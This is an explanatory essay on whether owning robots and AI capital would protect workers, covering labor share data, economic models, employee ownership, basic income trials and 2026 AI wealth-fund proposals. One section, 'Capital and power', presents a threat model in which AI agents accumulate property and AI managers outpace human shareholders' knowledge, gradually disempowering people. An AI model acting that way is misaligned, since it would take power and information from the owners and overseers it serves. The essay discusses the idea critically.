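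The superstar theory also poses a problem for Rotman. In 2014 he concluded from it that the biggest winners "will not be those owning conventional capital" but the people with the ideas behind new products and business models. A year later, in the closing paragraph of *Who Will Own the Robots?*, he wrote that "whoever owns the capital will benefit". He could reconcile the two by counting a founder's shares as capital, as statisticians do. But then the valuable asset is a stake in the few winning companies, and someone who owns an ordinary robot may earn very little from it once everyone else can buy one.

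Tax records show that the line between owners and workers is blurred near the top of the income distribution. In *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2019) found that profits at private American firms fall by about three-quarters when an owner retires or dies unexpectedly. These owners are typically doctors, lawyers, consultants and car dealers, and most of their "profit" seems to have been pay for their own work.

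Rotman reported in 2014 that the top 1 percent had captured 95 percent of American income growth between 2009 and 2012, counting capital gains. That figure makes his case look stronger than it is, because stock prices were near the bottom of a slump in 2009 and the rich had just lost more than anyone else. Economists also dispute the longer trend. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, in *Income Inequality in the United States* (2024), allocate untaxed and unreported income differently from Piketty and his colleagues, and find that the top 1 percent's share of income after taxes and government benefits has barely changed since the 1960s. Piketty's side rejects their treatment of unreported income. Few economists dispute that stock ownership is extremely concentrated, which would be a stronger basis for Rotman's argument.

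### Two models of a robot economy

Economists have also modeled what would happen if machines became good substitutes for people. The most pessimistic result comes from *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff, LaGarda and Sachs, 2015). In its model, people live for two periods, working and saving in the first and living off their savings in the second. The savings of the young pay for the next period's capital. Some workers write code, and the code lasts. When code becomes more durable, demand for programmers rises at first, and so do incomes. Later, the stock of old code competes with programmers writing new code, and their wages fall. The young then save less, the economy accumulates less capital, and later generations can end up poorer than their grandparents despite better technology.

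Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, find that automation increases both growth and inequality. They distinguish robots, which can replace workers, from ordinary capital such as buildings and conventional machinery, which makes workers more productive. When robots get cheaper, wages fall at first. The extra output then makes it worthwhile to invest in ordinary capital as well, which raises wages again, though this recovery can take generations.

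The two models reach different results largely because they make different assumptions about who saves. Benzell and his colleagues assume that workers' savings finance the capital stock, so a fall in wages reduces investment. Berg and his colleagues assume that only capitalists and skilled workers save. Falling wages for everyone else then don't reduce investment, output keeps rising, and nearly all the new capital belongs to people who were already well off. Neither assumption is quite true, since wealthy people leave money to their children, which weakens the first result, and ordinary workers save through pensions, which weakens the second.

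The second model is more useful for Rotman's argument because it describes the future he fears, a richer society whose owners take most of the gain. However, it doesn't show that this future is likely, because its assumption about saving builds in concentrated ownership from the start.

### Other reasons why the labor share fell

Automation is one of several possible explanations for the fall in labor's share so far. In *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (2015), Matthew Rognlie subtracted depreciation, the income that replaces worn-out capital, and found that housing accounted for nearly all of the long-term rise in capital's share in rich countries. Wealth that comes from a house's location has little to do with automation. But housing can explain only a little of the record low in labor's share in the United States, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics excludes homeowners'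 implicit rent from its business figures.

Another explanation is the growth of dominant firms. Imagine one company that pays its workers 70 percent of its revenue after materials and another that pays 40 percent. With equal sales, the labor share is 55 percent. If the second company grows to 70 percent of the market, the labor share drops to 49 percent, although neither company has changed the share it pays its workers. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, found that most of the decline in the American data came from sales moving toward firms with low labor shares. Technology may still be the cause if software lets the best firms grow so large. Weak competition policy may equally be the cause, since it would produce the same change in market shares.

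Some of the decline in labor's share comes from how it is measured. Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin (2013), in *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share*, traced about a third of the fall in the headline figure to the way statisticians estimate the earnings of the self-employed. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, found that the American labor share has hardly any downward trend under the old accounting rules, which treated research and software as running costs. National accountants now treat them as investment, which adds to measured capital income. The new rules are still the better guide to Rotman's question, since a company that writes valuable software owns it. Both papers predate the latest drop, from the 54 to 57 percent that was usual after 2010.

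Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, accepts that income has moved upward but denies that technology caused this. In *Rigged* (2016), he argues that patents and copyrights, which governments create and could shorten, allow companies to charge far more for software, drugs and equipment than they cost to produce. Without such monopolies, he says, robots would be cheap and customers would get most of the benefit. His argument shows that Rotman's premise is incomplete, because owning a machine pays well only while something keeps competitors from supplying the same machine for less. Baker's opponents reply that fewer companies would pay for research if rivals could copy the results at once. A company can also keep competitors out without patents, by keeping its methods secret or being the only one able to afford a factory.

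Gene Grossman and Ezra Oberfield observe in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (2022) that the published estimates add up to several times the actual decline. Many of the explanations must therefore describe the same change in different ways, so researchers can't work out automation's contribution by subtracting the others from the total.

### AI and the latest figures

There is little direct evidence about AI. Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI Innovation and the Labor Share in European Regions*, used data going back to 2000 and found that each doubling of a region's AI innovation went with a fall of 0.5 to 1.6 percent in its labor share, or 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points from a typical share of 52 percent. High- and medium-skilled workers lost the most, mainly through lower wages. The estimate covers regions that develop AI, mostly in years before offices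 used today's chatbots and agents, so it could be a poor guide to what happens in places that only adopt the technology.

In a November 2026 speech covered by Reuters in *Fed's Barr* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described two possible outcomes. Competition among AI companies might turn the technology into a cheap commodity, with widely shared gains. If a handful of companies win instead, a growing share of income would go to their owners, and the labor share would keep falling. Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, which makes it hard to blame the labor share's record low on AI systems doing people's jobs.

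US corporate earnings nonetheless grew by 23 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the economy grew by 6 percent in dollar terms, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). That implies earnings rose from about 11.5 to 13.4 percent of GDP. Xinhua reported in November that the chipmaker Nvidia had quarterly net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, or 56 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. At that pace it would earn about $260 billion a year, equivalent to roughly 6 percent of all US corporate earnings.

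Nvidia's profits show where some of the money from AI goes, but Nvidia can earn them without AI replacing any workers. When a company buys chips for a data center, Nvidia books the profit immediately, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. Total profits therefore rise during a construction boom, whether or not the data centers pay for themselves. If the boom ends and the chips have not earned back their cost, the buyers' shareholders will have lost money by owning them.

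## Sharing ownership, redistributing income or steering technology

Rotman's closing paragraph conflates two kinds of ownership, holding shares and owning a working machine. Neither guarantees a living to someone whose job disappears. If software replaces a bookkeeper who earns $50,000 a year and has $40,000 in a stock market fund, a 5 percent return leaves her with $2,000 a year.

A self-employed driver has a different problem, because competition can erode the gains from owning a driverless car. Freeman, in *The Future of Work*, describes a taxi driver who benefits at first from satellite navigation and ride-hailing apps, which save time, until driverless cabs push fares down. Suppose the driver buys a driverless car for $60,000. While such cars are scarce, it might earn $30,000 a year after costs. But other people will buy them too, until fares fall and each car earns only an ordinary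 return, or $3,000 a year at 5 percent. The driver then does no better than a shareholder with $60,000. In Freeman's story, the money goes to the owners of the cab company and of the firms that supply its software and sensors.

### Freeman's case for ownership

IZA World of Labor published Freeman's article on robot ownership on May 4, 2015, six weeks before Rotman's feature. Freeman asks readers to imagine a robot that does their job as well as they do and brings in the same income. Workers who own the robot keep that income and no longer have to spend their time working for it. If someone else owns the robot, the income goes to the owner and the displaced worker has to look for another job, probably at lower pay.

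This rests on what Freeman calls the three laws of robo-economics, which he sets out most fully in *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work* (2018). Machines become better substitutes for people over time. They also get cheaper, which pushes down wages wherever they compete with people. The effect on incomes therefore depends on who owns the machines. In *The Future of Work*, he instead words the last law as a prediction that wages will fall in occupations undergoing robotization, which wage data could refute. The 2018 version is harder to refute, but it is close to a truism.

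Freeman doesn't expect mass unemployment, because of comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work where its relative advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest. His example, in *Harvard economist Richard Freeman on the risks of robotization of the economy* (2016), is a robot that is twice as good as a person at driving but only 50 percent better at picking blueberries. Say a person can drive 10 trips or pick 10 kilos in a day, and a robot can drive 20 trips or pick 15 kilos. If the robot drives and the person picks, they produce 20 trips and 10 kilos. If the robot picks those 10 kilos instead, it has a third of the day left for driving, and the two complete only about 17 trips, so there is still work for the person.

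If a robot costs $30 a day to rent, it picks berries for $2 a kilo, so no farmer will pay a person more than $20 for 10 kilos. If the rent falls to $15, the most the person can earn is $10. A legal minimum wage above that would eliminate the job, so comparative advantage guarantees work only to people who are free to accept very low pay.

Freeman prefers ownership to taxes and transfers mainly for political reasons. He writes in IZA World of Labor that unions have lost much of their power and that tight budgets and aging populations limit what welfare states can do. This is the weakest part of his case, because a country that can't agree to redistribute income may find it just as hard to redistribute capital. Tax breaks for employee ownership reduce government revenue, and a public fund needs public money to buy its shares.

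### Who would receive the returns

A worker who loses $10,000 a year in pay needs $200,000 of capital earning 5 percent to replace it. If inflation is 2 percent and she wants her capital to keep up with it, she can spend only about 3 percent a year and needs roughly $333,000.

Employee ownership provides much less than that. The main American form, the employee stock ownership plan, is a trust that buys the employer's shares out of profits and pays workers a retirement income. By Freeman's 2018 figures, 15.5 million people worked for firms with such plans or similar ones in 2015, and their stakes totaled $286 billion. That is about $18,500 per worker, which yields about $920 a year. About a fifth of all workers at American private firms own stock in their employer, and their median holding is $10,000. The mean is more than four times as high, partly because managers and well-paid professionals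 hold bigger stakes.

Profit-sharing is more common and pays the median participant about $2,000 a year. It gives workers part of the income from capital but no ownership of it, so the payments normally stop when the job does. That makes it a poor defense against automation, since a worker replaced by a machine loses her bonus along with her wage, whereas she would keep the value of any shares she owned.

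Freeman argues that employee ownership partly pays for itself by making firms more productive. The meta-analysis he cites found a correlation of 0.04 between employee ownership and firm performance, so ownership accounts for less than 0.2 percent of the variation between firms. His figures on job security are more striking. Among workers with a stake in their firm, 2.3 percent reported a layoff, compared with 9.9 percent of those without one. But this may be because stable firms are more likely to offer shares. Freeman expects smaller gains from firms that adopt employee ownership for a tax break.

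Workers who own shares in their employer can lose their job and their savings at the same time. Freeman cites an estimate that people should keep no more than 10 to 15 percent of their assets in their own firm. He replies that firms with share plans go bankrupt less often and that many also offer a separate, diversified pension. This reply works better for ordinary business risk than for automation. Shares in a cab company compensate its drivers if the company buys driverless cars, but they become worthless if a rival does and takes all its customers.

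Pension funds spread the risk over many companies. In 1976 the management writer Peter Drucker predicted that by 1985 American workers would own at least half of all corporate equity through their pension funds, but their share leveled off a little above the 35 percent he had estimated for the early 1970s. Pensions also pay out at retirement, so they don't help someone who loses her job at 45, and people with few years of paid work accumulate little.

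A public wealth fund can include people who have never had a job. Norway's was worth $193,000 per person in 2017, according to Freeman, close to the $200,000 in the calculation above. The Norwegian government uses the returns to support public spending rather than paying them to individuals. Alaska's fund, which also draws on oil revenue, pays every resident an equal yearly dividend, which has ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,269 in 2008. Politicians can cut such a dividend just as they can cut a welfare payment. In 2016, Alaska's governor vetoed half of it to reduce a budget deficit.

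Few countries have oil revenue like Norway's to build a fund with. *Ownership and inequality in the robotic age*, from the British think tank IPPR, estimates that jobs machines could technically do pay £290 billion a year, a third of all wages in Britain. A fund earning 5 percent a year would need £5.8 trillion to replace all those wages. These jobs may not all be automated, but replacing even a tenth of the wages would take £580 billion.

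### How people without savings could buy in

CESJ, an American group that campaigns for wider capital ownership, promotes a proposal to let people buy shares on credit and repay the loan out of the dividends. Suppose someone borrows $10,000 at 4 percent interest to buy shares that pay 7 percent in dividends. She receives $700 in the first year, pays $400 in interest and uses the other $300 to reduce the debt. If the dividends stay the same and she keeps putting them all toward the loan, she owns the shares outright after about 22 years. But if the dividend is only 2 percent, it doesn't cover the interest, and she has to sell shares or find the money elsewhere. People without other assets would therefore probably need a government guarantee to borrow, and taxpayers would then bear the risk.

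Governments can also give people capital. The US tax law of July 2025 provides $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 through 2028, in an account that invests in stock index funds. With a 5 percent annual return and no further deposits, the account would hold about $2,400 after 18 years, enough to generate $120 a year at the same rate.

Delay may make the problem harder. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarizes an argument that inequality could become fixed once AI does all the work, including founding companies. Nobody could get rich by working, and everyone would have equally good investment advice, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Someone who starts with $1 million would stay a hundred times richer than someone who starts with $10,000. In practice the gap would probably widen, because the poorer person would have to spend her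 returns on living expenses. Freeman also wants governments to act early, while firms still need workers' help to install the machines.

### Capital and power

Ownership might provide an income without giving people much control. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (May 2024), by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, compares humanity in an AI economy to the landowning aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but they lost their dominance to industrialists within one or two centuries. The new wealth came from factories and railways rather than farmland, and landowners could not easily buy a share of every new venture.

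Millidge expects the same to happen to human owners if AI agents can trade and accumulate property. If 1 percent of the original owners' share of the economy goes to newcomers in each round of investment, that share halves after 69 rounds. If half goes to newcomers each time, it falls to an eighth of its original size after three rounds. Managers also know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and Millidge thinks this gap will grow when the managers are AI systems.

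Readers discussing the essay on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others answered that this counts only the families that survived, and pointed to the French royals. A better objection was that AI systems that faithfully served their human owners would let them manage their capital with the same speed and knowledge as their competitors, so their wealth need not leak away. The law also doesn't currently let AI systems own property, and legislators could keep it that way.

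Even if Millidge is right, people might live well. If owners go from holding all of an economy of 100 to holding a tenth of an economy of 10,000, they become ten times richer. People could have the earnings and leisure Rotman promised even after losing control, at least while whoever holds power respects property rights. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to a related argument, accepts that wages may end but expects a small fraction of people to keep drawing large incomes from capital. For everyone else, the distribution of capital among humans would matter long before any contest with machines.

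### Cash without shares

Ford's answer to a jobless future is a basic income. Socialists had been suggesting the same thing for generations, as Common Dreams (2015) noted. In *Rise of the Robots*, Ford proposes about $10,000 a year for American adults, at a cost of around $2 trillion, partly offset by cutting other benefits. He would pay a little more to people who finish school, so that the guarantee does not discourage education.

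A basic income can start as soon as a government raises the taxes to pay for it, whereas a fund would need $40 trillion to generate $2 trillion a year at a 5 percent return. Otherwise, the two are more alike than their supporters suggest, because a 50 percent tax on a company's future profits gives the government roughly the same money as owning half its shares. Shares can also carry voting rights, but the government would have to buy or seize them.

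Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reviewed Ford's book for the magazine Reason in 2015. He thought Ford's real concern was inequality and the robots were a distraction. Hanson later suggested that people who fear automation could buy insurance that pays out only if robots take most jobs. He is right that a basic income that begins now needs a justification that doesn't rest on a forecast. The insurance would be hard to provide, because insurers would have to own enough robots to pay everyone at once, and it would in effect be another way of spreading ownership.

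Recent trials of regular cash payments have found different effects on work. In the OpenResearch study, which Sam Altman of OpenAI helped to fund, 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, while a comparison group received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and her colleagues reported in 2024 that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and earned about $1,500 a year less, not counting the payments. In a German trial with results published in 2025, 122 people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years and did not work less. Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, and in the second year they worked about six days more than the comparison group.

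These results ease the worry that people would stop working, but the recipients knew the money would stop, which is a good reason to keep a job. The trials also didn't raise taxes to cover the cost. Alaska's dividend is permanent and goes to everyone. Freeman cites a study by Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu that found no effect on total employment and an increase in part-time work. The dividend is far too small to live on, however, so we can learn little from it about how people would behave on $10,000 a year.

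### Choosing which machines to build

The British economist Anthony Atkinson wanted governments to help shape technology, which proposals for shared ownership and basic income take as given. The first of the 15 proposals in his *Inequality: What Can Be Done?* (2015) is that governments should encourage innovation that makes workers more employable. Governments already influence what engineers build because they fund much basic research, buy technology and employ many people. Atkinson was especially concerned with services such as care, where human contact is part of what people value. He saw no need to choose between steering technology and sharing its returns, and also proposed a capital grant for every young adult, a public investment fund and an income for people who contribute to society through work, study or care.

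Tax policy is one way to steer technology. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), estimate that the United States taxes labor at 25 percent or more and equipment and software at about 5 percent. Suppose a worker would do a job for $45,000 after tax and a machine could do it for $54,000 before tax. At those rates, the employer pays $60,000 for the worker and about $57,000 for the machine. The employer buys the machine, even though the worker would be $9,000 cheaper without taxes. Equalizing the rates would prevent this kind of automation without requiring officials to judge any particular technology.

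Going further is harder, because the same tool can replace one worker and help another. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb make this objection in *The Turing Transformation* (2023). Satellite navigation automated the knowledge of streets that London's cab drivers had spent years memorizing, which let many less experienced people earn money by driving. A government that had protected the cab drivers' skill would have kept these new drivers out.

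Rotman moved toward this approach after 2015. In *How to Solve AI's Inequality Problem* (2022), he took up Brynjolfsson's argument that researchers were too focused on imitating human abilities and should build tools that extend them. In his 2023 article on ChatGPT and the economy, he described an experiment in which the chatbot helped the least skilled writers most, and argued that society still had to decide how to use such systems. In both articles, he gave more attention to the purpose of the machines than to their ownership.

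Workers can influence that choice without owning anything. German law gives employees seats on the boards of large companies. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining found that companies with employees on their boards invested, if anything, more in capital, which suggests that giving workers a voice doesn't have to mean fewer machines.

### Proposals for sharing the gains from AI

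Proposals for public ownership multiplied in 2026. On April 6, OpenAI published a policy paper that included a public wealth fund, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* explains that the fund would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. In June, President Trump told reporters that he was interested in federal stakes in leading AI developers and open to sharing the returns with the public. A senior South Korean official had already suggested a "citizen dividend" from AI's excess profits, according to Bao (2026), a Chinese report on an American "AI dividend for all". In August, the British member of parliament Liam Byrne (2026) called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine*.

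Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest, with a June 18 bill that would transfer half the stock of every company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue to a sovereign wealth fund, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and expects a 5 percent dividend to pay every American $1,000 a year, Fortune (2026) reports. The arithmetic works, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each of 340 million people. But the companies would owe their other shareholders the same dividend, so they would have to pay out $700 billion a year, more than two and a half times what Nvidia earns at its current pace. The $1,000 would also replace only a tenth of the lost pay in the earlier example.

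According to Tom's Hardware, the bill would also give half of the companies' voting shares to a commission of seven presidential nominees, which could use them to block decisions. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to government ownership because he feared it would lead to mass surveillance, Bao reports. Nonvoting shares would address much of that objection and pay the same dividend, but they would not provide the public control that Sanders wants. Most Americans polled in a survey covered by Tilo (2026), in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*, supported transferring half the stock.

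Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may welcome a public shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that relies on AI dividends would lose money whenever it restrained the companies that pay them.

Some economists, including Trammell and Patel, who expect AI to make Piketty right about the future, favor a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners can't escape it by moving their assets. The tax would apply to all kinds of wealth, while a fund like Sanders's would depend on a single industry. If competition makes AI cheap, the profits may go to the hospitals, retailers and manufacturers that use it, and a fund that holds only AI companies would miss them. A fund with shares across the whole stock market,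 like Norway's, would collect some of the gain either way.
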